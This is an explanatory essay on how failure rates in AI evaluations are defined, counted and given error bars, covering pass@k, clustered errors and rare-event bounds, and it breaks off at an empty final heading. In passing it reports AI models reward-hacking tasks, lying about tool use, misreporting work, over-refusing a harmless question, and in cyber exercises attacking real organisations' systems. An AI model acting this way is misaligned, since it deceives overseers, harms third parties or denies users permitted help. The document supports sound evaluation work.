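# How failure rates are defined and reported in AI capability and safety evaluations

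## What must be specified before a failure rate has a meaning

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give an AI model a set of questions, tasks or requests, record what it does, and score the record against a criterion. Most evaluations produce a rate, such as the share of programming tasks that a model could not finish or the share of requests for weapons instructions that it answered. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and companies base large decisions on it. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these decisions include whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should cover. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that people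 designed.

The conventions for building and reading these fractions are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. NIST also asked which terms the field should standardise.

### Capability and safety

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task, such as solving a physics problem, repairing a program, or breaking into a practice network. A safety evaluation tests whether a model does things it should not do, and whether safeguards such as filters and monitors work when someone tries to get past them.

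Evaluators differ on what counts as a safety evaluation. For Anthropic, it measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to specific capabilities. It covers malicious requests and innocent ones that carry a high risk of harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also applies the term to tests of safety-relevant capabilities, so a test of hacking skill is a safety evaluation for the Forum but not for Anthropic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, distinguishes capability evaluations, propensity evaluations and tests of safeguards in its *Best Practice* guidance. This finer division is more useful for counting failures because the same number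 can be a good result in one kind of test and a bad one in another.

A 90% success rate is good news on a mathematics test. It is alarming in a jailbreaking study, where researchers rework forbidden requests until the model complies, because success there means that the attack worked. Tests of dangerous skills are harder to interpret because both readings apply at once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes beside a chart of results from cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking, that higher success rates are better. That is right as a reading of skill, but a higher rate is also a reason to worry for anyone estimating what a criminal could do with the model.

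Refusals cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. When evaluators are testing whether a model can write working attack code, a refusal leaves them unable to tell, and OpenAI lists refusals among the reasons a capability score can understate what a model can do. In a test of the model's safeguards, the same refusal counts as a pass. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a user in a suicidal crisis is itself a failure.

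### Items, trials and sessions

An item is one question, task or request in a test set. A trial is one independent run of the model on an item. Evaluators often run many trials per item because a language model generates its words partly at random, so its answers to the same request may differ. The International Network warns that outputs still vary with the randomness setting at zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests.

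A session is one whole conversation or one whole run of an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. The glossary of the Network's guidance, which mostly leaves agents aside, defines items and trials but not sessions. The distinction between responses and sessions hardly matters in a test of single questions, since each trial produces one response. But a long conversation with twenty replies, one of them harmful, is one failure in twenty if the evaluator counts responses and one in one if the evaluator counts sessions. Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well and still "respond inappropriately by the fifth". A test that stops after one message cannot detect that failure, whichever unit the evaluator counts.

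### The four choices

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows two questions from the journal clubs of laboratory science: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? For a failure rate, neither question has an answer until the evaluator specifies what counts as a failure, what the denominator is, who or what grades the results, and how to treat results that nobody can score.

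The failure event is the behaviour that counts as a failure under the evaluation's written criterion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes several that the company tests for in its GPT‑6.2 models, including bypassing an explicit denial, concealing an obstacle from the user, and taking destructive actions. An agent that deletes a database and then reports that all went well has done two of these things in one session, and the evaluator must decide whether to count one failure or two. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply that rule identically, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

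The denominator is what the evaluator divides the failures by: responses, items, sessions, users, or attack goals. A rate's name is a poor guide to its denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually reflects the share of attack goals met, rather than the share of attacks that succeed, where a goal is an underlying harmful request such as help with building a phishing website. If an attacker tries fifty rewordings of that request and one works, the success rate is 2% by attacks but 100% by goals, provided a single success is enough to meet the goal.

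The grader is the person, program or language model that decides whether a response is a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the grader, *J*, from the true criterion, *s*. Each takes a request and its response and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The published rate is calculated from *J*, even though the rate of interest is the one under *s*. Because nobody can apply *s* directly at scale, the International Network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks evaluators to report how well the grader agrees with human experts, and suggests grading with a different model from the one under test.

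Some trials have no clear pass or fail. The program crashes, time runs out, or the model cheats or refuses a task meant to test its ability. Sometimes the task itself is at fault. OpenAI mentions missing files, unreliable services, and scoring rules that require details the task never stated. The evaluator can count such trials as passes or failures, drop them, or rerun them.

The four choices can change the failure rate even when the model's output stays the same. Other settings affect the rate by changing what the model does. In a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A report therefore also needs to state the budget, the tools and the safeguards.

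These choices, together with the population of requests and the conditions of testing, determine the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drug trial. Survival rates of 65% on a new treatment and 40% on the old one do not show that the new treatment is better if the researchers followed the new group for two years and the old group for three. A larger sample would reduce the statistical error in each rate but would not correct for the difference in follow-up time.

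### An invented example

In this invented example, an evaluator sends a model 200 harmful requests 5 times each, which gives 1,000 responses. The model gives a harmful answer in 2 of the 5 trials for six requests, in 3 of the 5 for another six, and in none for the remaining 188. That makes 12 + 18 = 30 failures. Of the other 970 responses, 20 can't be scored, for example because the connection dropped mid-answer. The first three rows of the table count those 20 as passes.

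| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed responses, out of all responses | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Requests that fail at least once | 12 / 200 | 6.0% |
| Requests that fail in most of their trials | 6 / 200 | 3.0% |
| Failed responses, dropping the 20 unscorable ones | 30 / 980 | 3.06% |
| Failed responses, counting the 20 as failures | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |

Every row describes the same model on the same day. The first and third rows agree only by coincidence. If each of the twelve requests had failed in 3 of 5 trials, the share of failed responses would be 3.6% and the share of requests that mostly fail would be 6.0%. The International Network notes more generally that the method of combining trials within an item changes what the evaluator is measuring, and it asks evaluators to document both the metric and the method.

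The choices also interact. Counting the 20 unscorable responses as failures raises the per-response rate to 5.0% whichever requests they belong to, but the per-request rate depends on how they are distributed. If they all belong to the twelve requests that already fail, it stays at 6.0%. If each belongs to a different request that had no other failure, 32 of the 200 requests fail and the rate is 16.0%. A reader who knows only that "unscorable results count as failures" cannot tell which of these happened.

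### The grader's decision against the truth

The example has so far assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that an imperfect one grades all 1,000 responses, of which 30 are truly harmful, and that the evaluator counts the 20 broken-off answers as harmless. The grader's decisions fall into four cells, again with invented numbers.

| | Grader marks a failure | Grader marks no failure |
|---|---|---|
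| The response is a failure | 27 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) |
| The response is not a failure | 10 (false positives) | 960 (true negatives) |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures, here 27 of 30, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-failures that the grader marks as failures, here 10 of 970, or about 1%. The evaluator would publish 37 failures in 1,000, or 3.7%, when the true rate is 3.0%. An evaluator who knows the TPR and FPR can correct for much of this error.

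The two rates have different denominators, and people easily confuse the FPR with the share of flags that are wrong. Here 10 of the 37 flags (27%) are wrong, although the FPR is 1%. When failures are rare, harmless responses are so numerous that they account for many of the flags, even with a careful grader.

Filling in the rows of the table requires a source of truth, which in practice is often another model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after replying. The method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The unit is the conversation, and the stronger classifier's flags stand in for the truth. If the stronger classifier misses a harmful conversation, that conversation goes in the harmless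 row, and a correct flag from Claude counts as a false positive. This may be a realistic concern, since Zhang and colleagues credit self-assessment with revealing large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

### Three meanings of "false positive"

A false positive is a case that a person or program has flagged as having a property it lacks. AI evaluations use the term in at least three contexts, each with a different property and a different flagger.

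In the table above, a grader marks a harmless answer as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers testing jailbreaks found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of answering safely, which both their rule-based grader and their GPT‑4 grader often misjudged as harmful. The graders rarely made this mistake on other models. These errors make a model look more dangerous than it is, and they distort comparisons when they affect one model more often than another.

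A safeguard can also block or divert a legitimate request. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5, and the safety filter wrongly flagged the question as dangerous and switched him to a less capable model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Such an error hurts the user but may not change the model's measured rate of harmful answers. In an evaluation of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests, the blocked question is a failure. The filter's flag is a false positive, but a grader that marks the block as a failure has produced a *true* positive, so two engineers could correctly use opposite terms when discussing the same blocked question.

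In the remaining sense, the error is in the verdict on a whole model, when evaluators conclude that it has a capability it lacks. According to OpenAI, this nearly happened with GPT‑5.4 at METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR first estimated from the model's success rate that it had a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, meaning that it could be expected to complete, at a set level of reliability, tasks that take a person about that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a company had set its danger threshold at 10 hours (an invented figure), the errors in scoring individual trials would have put the model on the wrong side of it.

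The denominators differ too. A grader's false-positive rate is a share of harmless responses, and a safeguard's is a share of legitimate requests or conversations. For verdicts, it would be a share of models that lack the capability. There are too few such models for the rate to mean much, so people argue about verdict errors case by case.

### Two ways of counting

Evaluators who agree on all these terms still disagree about which figure to put at the top of a report. Some prefer an average rate, the share of responses or tasks that fail across a test set or across real use, because it indicates how much failure to expect in ordinary operation. Others prefer a figure based on repeated attempts, because an attacker can ask again until something works and a business may need an agent that gets the job right every time. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials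 on an item succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all *k* do. In the invented test, the first group would report 3.0% and the second 6.0%. The choice depends on five questions: whether a rate in one unit can be converted into a rate in another; which behaviours count as failures, and whether needless refusals are among them; how much the grader's mistakes change the figure; what to do with refusals, crashes, cheating and other results that are hard to score; and how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers when the rates are used to judge the whole model.

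## The case for an average rate, on test items or in real use

The best argument for an average rate is that it converts directly into an expected number of failures. If 0.02% of a model's responses are harmful and the model will write ten million responses next month, its developer should expect about 2,000 harmful ones, whether they go to 2,000 different people or to the same fifty. The average is also the chance that a response picked at random is a failure, which is about as close as a single figure can come to describing a typical user's experience.

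Averages are also easier to compare between laboratories. In the invented test of 200 requests, running ten trials per request instead of five would estimate the same per-response rate more precisely. But the share of requests that fail at least once would probably rise above 6.0%, because a request that fails one time in twenty would have more chances to fail. The at-least-once figure also doesn't distinguish a request that fails in two trials out of five from one that fails in all five.

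### Error bars when trials share an item

An average also has well-understood error bars. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless sampling would give. For *N* independent pass/fail results with failure rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). If 3.0% of 1,000 responses fail, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.9% to 4.1%.

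This interval is too narrow if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the 200 requests, because the 1,000 responses are not independent. All 30 failures come from 12 requests, and once a request has drawn one harmful answer, its other answers are much likelier than 3% to be harmful. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. The remedy here is to work out the share of failures for each request (0.4 for six of them, 0.6 for another six, 0 for the remaining 188) and measure how widely those 200 shares scatter around their mean:

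SE = √( Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ) = √( 2.94 / (200 × 199) ) = 0.86 percentage points

Here *sᵢ* is the share for request *i*, *s̄* is the mean of these shares and *n* is the number of requests. The interval widens to between 1.3% and 4.7%, so the 1,000 responses estimate the average about as precisely as 400 independent ones would. The correction matters more when the failures are concentrated in fewer requests. With the same 3.0% average, the standard error would be 0.5 points if the 30 failures had fallen on 30 different requests, and 1.2 points if six requests had failed all five times.

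In this field, the advice to use clustered standard errors goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller borrowed the method from the social sciences. His formula adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of results in the same cluster, and the term is large when the two results tend to agree. Each cluster counts as one observation if its results always agree, and the formula gives the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three public tests whose questions come in related groups.

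| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The clusters in the table are different questions about one passage, or translations of one problem. Miller measured the threefold difference on such clusters, but *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. Miller does say that the same logic applies to repeated answers, and that a standard error pooled over all of them is invalid. According to *evalci*, the field already had the statistics but lacked a standard, tested program for applying them. *scBench* (2026), which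 tests AI agents on 394 problems in analyzing gene activity in single cells, is one evaluation that follows Miller's advice. It runs each problem three times, averages the results, and then computes an interval across problems.

Miller's decomposition of the variance also tells an evaluator how to spend a fixed budget:

Var(estimate) = ( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K* ) / *n*

Var(*x*) is the variance between items in their true failure rates, E[*σ*²] is the average variance between answers to the same item, and *K* is the number of trials per item. More trials per item shrink only the E[*σ*²]/*K* term, whereas more items shrink the contribution of both terms. In the invented test, doubling the trials to ten per request would lower the standard error from 0.86 to about 0.81 points. Sending 400 requests five times each would take the same total number of trials and lower it to about 0.61. Even unlimited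 trials on the original 200 requests would leave it at about 0.75.

Miller warns against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) to make repeated answers agree. Doing so alters the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions. In his example of a true/false test, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

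To compare two models that answered the same questions, Miller advises taking the difference in their scores on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and the shared difficulty cancels out. Under simple assumptions, he calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. With 198 questions answered once each, and noisier scores, the smallest difference a tester could detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. Answering each question ten times lowers this to 7.5 points.

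None of these formulas accounts for changes in the set-up. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI altered several published results for GPT‑6 Astra after launch, including a hallucination rate first reported as 4.2%. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. Noise of that size would matter little for a score of 80%, but it could be nearly as large as a 4.2% failure rate.

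### A fixed set of questions or all similar questions

The 0.86-point error applies to estimates of how the model would do on other requests like these 200. Someone who cares only about these 200 needs a smaller error bar, about 0.42 points in the invented test, because the only remaining source of chance is the randomness of the answers. The ordinary figure of 0.54 is therefore too small for estimates about other requests and too large for estimates about these 200.

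*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued in February as report AI 800-3, formally distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. An evaluator who reports one percentage without saying which is meant has not specified the estimand, even if the criterion, the denominator and the grader are all clear.

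Keller and colleagues also propose a way to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, for one AI model, it reads:

log( *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) ) = *a* + *bᵢ*

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer to question *i*, a scale that keeps the probability *pᵢ* between 0 and 1. The term *a* is the model's overall ability, and *bᵢ* is how much easier or harder question *i* is than the average. The analyst assumes that the *bᵢ* all come from one bell curve and estimates its width, rather than estimating each *bᵢ* separately. This pulls the estimate for each question towards those for the other questions, so a question that the model got right five times out of five gets an estimated probability below 1. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a statistical model of this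 kind, with one such term per prompt, to account for repeated runs of the same prompts with web search on and off.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave nearly the same accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual simple average gave intervals that were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three methods. Running more trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider overall, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the larger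 population.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, which safety data may not meet. In the invented test, 188 requests never fail and 12 fail about half the time, and a single bell curve of difficulty does not obviously fit that pattern. NIST points out that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Nobody drew the questions at random, which is a harder problem. Miller describes his population of similar questions as hypothetical and unseen, and no formula can show that 200 requests written by one team represent it.

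### Rates in real use

Sampling from a model's actual traffic removes much of this doubt, because the evaluator can draw at random from a population that really exists. It can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some problems emerge only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

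The evaluator still has to choose a unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of serious distress, both as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages. These rates measure distress among users rather than failures by the model, but they show how much a rate can depend on the unit.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Ratio |
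|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

A single message is enough to count a user for the week, while all of that user's other messages add to the message denominator. In the suicide row, the two rates also use different criteria. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation. Under the broader criterion, the user rate could only be the same or higher. The per-user rate is the natural one for a service estimating how many people might need help, and a rate of 0.07% means 700 people in every million weekly users. The per-message rate is better for estimating how often the model has to handle such a message well.

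OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT‑5 cut the share of undesirable responses to difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in real use by customers, but it did not give the absolute rates behind that figure. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compliance with OpenAI's criteria rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

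*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports absolute rates. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT‑5 grader checked the last response in each sampled conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the results beside GPT‑5.4's failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

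| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2 in production, per 100,000 responses | GPT‑5.4 in production, per 100,000 responses | GPT‑5.4 on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | no such test |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | no such test |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 5.7% |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.0% |

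The self-harm rate on the selected prompts, 1.3%, is about 350 times the rate in production. That gap is acceptable in a stress test, but a reader who took 1.3% as the rate users encounter would be badly wrong. The extremism row is more worrying because the selected prompts produced no failures, while the production rate rose more than fivefold between the two models. A set built from the failures of older models may lack the prompts on which a newer one fails.

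Production rates can be measured only after release. Williams and colleagues tried to estimate them earlier by taking conversations from the previous model's traffic, cutting each off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next response. Among 13 cases in which a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, against 7 for Challenging Prompts. Its estimates of the rates were less reliable. "Calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses from GPT‑5.4, compared with a forecast of 1.7. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT‑5.2's rates would stay the same, partly because many of them barely changed.

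The sample behind these "typical user" figures also leaves out business accounts, developers using the API, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Figures for later models can be harder to read as averages. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT‑6 Astra, for example, compares it with GPT‑5.6 Sol on a selected sample of challenging requests from production.

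Outsiders usually cannot sample private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. OpenAI models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. For GPT‑5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the resulting rates were on average within roughly a factor of three of the production rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours tied to agents and tools, such as misreporting finished work, so WildChat is a much better substitute for ordinary chat traffic than for agent traffic.

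### When failures are rare or absent

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. If the 1,000 responses are five answers to each of 200 requests, the safe choice for *n* is 200, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

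Sheahan and Carroll use the rule in the other direction, noting that with 100,000 samples, a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A failure that appears in the data may still go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues looked for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses, for which the 3/*n* rule would give a bound of about 0.4 per 100,000. They claimed only to rule out new kinds more common than 2.9 per 100,000. They assumed that reviewers would be sure to recognise a new behaviour only after it had occurred ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours at once.

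A rate based on only a few failures is imprecise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In three incidents, a model meant to attack a fictional target in a closed exercise instead broke into a real organisation's systems. Three in 141,006 is about 2.1 per 100,000, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.4 to 6.2 if the runs are treated as independent.

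The three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs would give a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. But four of the six were runs of the same exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website, and all four attacked the real company. Because these four runs share a cause, counting incidents is the more cautious basis for an interval. Even then, it is doubtful that the other runs are independent, since many may share an exercise and its faults.

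The numerator covers only the cases that Anthropic detected. In a September update, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident and brought the total to seven runs. Dividing four incidents by the original 141,006 would be wrong, because the missed transcripts belong in the denominator too. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further incidents of similar severity. Four in 481 million is about 0.8 per 100 million, some 2,500 times lower than the first rate, largely because most of those transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of failure. btw.media similarly described the 141,006 figure as "the scope of a review, not a universal failure rate".

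### Inputs that fail every time

Critics of averages object that a low rate can hide a few inputs on which the model always fails. Suppose two models each face 10,000 requests and fail at an average rate of 0.1%. One has a 0.1% chance of failing on any request, while the other fails every time on ten particular requests. The two models can therefore pose very different risks if someone can repeat a request, even though their averages are equal.

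Anthropic's incidents may be a real example of this. After the review, Anthropic rebuilt one of the three situations as a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation predicts real-world conduct. Still, the results suggest that the rate of 2 per 100,000 was low because the situation was rare, and that the model was quite likely to do harm when the situation arose.

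Defenders of averages can reply that evaluators can measure the concentration of failures from the same data and report it beside the average. Mixed models separate the variation between questions from the variation within them. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. The pattern was reversed when they judged whether arguments were logically valid. In a safety test, a list of the worst items would serve a similar purpose. Concentration also doesn't change the expected total number of failures, provided the mix of requests stays the same.

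Evaluators can also use stratified sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest, drawing extra conversations from high-risk groups and then correcting for the imbalance. If high-risk conversations make up 1% of traffic but half the sample, the evaluator calculates a failure rate for each half and weights the two rates at 1% and 99%. The result is still an average over real use, but the estimate for high-risk conversations is much better.

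This answers much of the objection, but only for inputs that the sample contains or that the evaluator knows to look for. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. They add that stratified sampling would not help if a new model could do things that old conversations never prompt it to do. The weights are also a problem because they describe how ordinary users behave. An attacker who has found a request that always works will keep sending it, so the average over everyone else's traffic is a poor guide to how often the attacker will succeed.

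## The case for counting over repeated attempts

An attacker whose request is refused can usually ask again, and one harmful answer may be enough. Once a model has given working instructions for a weapon, refusing later requests doesn't undo the harm. An evaluator concerned with such an attacker measures the share of attack goals the attacker would reach within a realistic number of attempts.

People who rely on an agent need to know how consistently it succeeds. An airline that lets an agent change bookings, for example, needs to know how likely the agent is to handle the same request correctly every time it comes up. An agent that usually handles the request correctly but sometimes fails may have a respectable average success rate and still be unfit for the job.

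### Pass@k and pass^k

The usual measure for the first problem is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* trials on an item succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made it standard in tests of programming with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, though they credit Kulal and colleagues (2019) with using it first. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write programs, 164 programming problems and ran automatic tests on its answers. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each, and produced at least one correct program for 70.2% with 100 answers each.

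The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to run exactly *k* trials per item and check whether any succeeded, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead ran *n* = 200 trials per problem and counted the *c* successes. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. The estimate for one item is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

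The measure for the second problem is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* trials succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed it for customer-service agents. Its estimate is the share of choices that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The evaluator averages the estimates over items to get a figure for the whole test set. Both formulas need at least *k* trials per item and reduce to the ordinary success rate *c*/*n* when *k* is 1.

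The attacker's pass@k and the model's pass^k add up to 100%, because the model stays safe through *k* attempts exactly when none of them works. In the invented test of 200 harmful requests, counting a harmful answer as a success for the attacker gives a pass@k of 3.0% for one attempt, 4.8% for two, 5.7% for three and 6.0% for five. The model's pass^k, the probability that it answers safely every time, is 97.0%, 95.2%, 94.3% and 94.0% for the same numbers of attempts.

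A high pass@k only helps someone who can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of *k* answers, as chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, wrote at least one correct program in 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead picked the program with the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, it was correct for only 44.5%. Someone breaking into a network can see whether an attempt worked, but an amateur asking for help with chemistry may be unable to tell one correct answer from 99 wrong ones, in which case pass@100 would overstate the danger from that person.

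The best settings also depend on *k*. For one small Codex model, a sampling temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1, and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. The higher temperature makes answers more varied, so 100 attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes the settings for single attempts may therefore understate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

### Three successes in ten attempts

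The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones", on which an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

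| Estimate | April version (3 of 10) | Later checkpoint (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 60% |
| pass@2 | 53% | 87% |
| pass@5 | 92% | 100% |
| pass^2 | 7% | 33% |
| pass^5 | 0% | 2% |

For the April version, pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, and pass^2 is C(3, 2)/C(10, 2) = 3/45, or about 7%. A criminal using the model would probably succeed within five tries at a network like this one, but a security firm probably couldn't get it to complete two such exercises in a row. With a 30% success rate, the shortcut 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k* gives 83% for pass@5 instead of 92%, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is biased.

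Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 7%, as would three or fewer if it were above 65%. For five independent attempts on the same network, the ends of that interval give a pass@5 of anywhere from 29% to over 99%. The 100% in the table is no more certain. The later checkpoint gets that figure simply because it failed four of its ten attempts, so any five of the ten include a success.

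The two results also don't establish by themselves that the later checkpoint is better. If both versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the later checkpoint also completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version had never completed it. All these calculations apply only to the particular networks tested.

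AISI also described Mythos Preview as the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Unlike a 30% success rate, this claim concerns whether something has ever happened. One completed run shows that the model can do it under the test conditions, whether it was one of ten runs or one of a thousand. Whether the model was the first is less certain, because an earlier model might have finished once if AISI had given it more runs. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each at the full budget, but gave several older models only five, and GPT-4o none. No completions in ten runs is compatible with a true completion rate of up to 26%, and none in five with up to 45%.

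The average number of steps completed is more informative about the gap between models. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. But 22 of 32 is 69%, more than twice the 30% that AISI would report with the session as the denominator. The session is the better unit for an evaluator who cares about the loss of the whole network, although an attacker who completes 22 steps may already have stolen something valuable.

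### Attackers who try again

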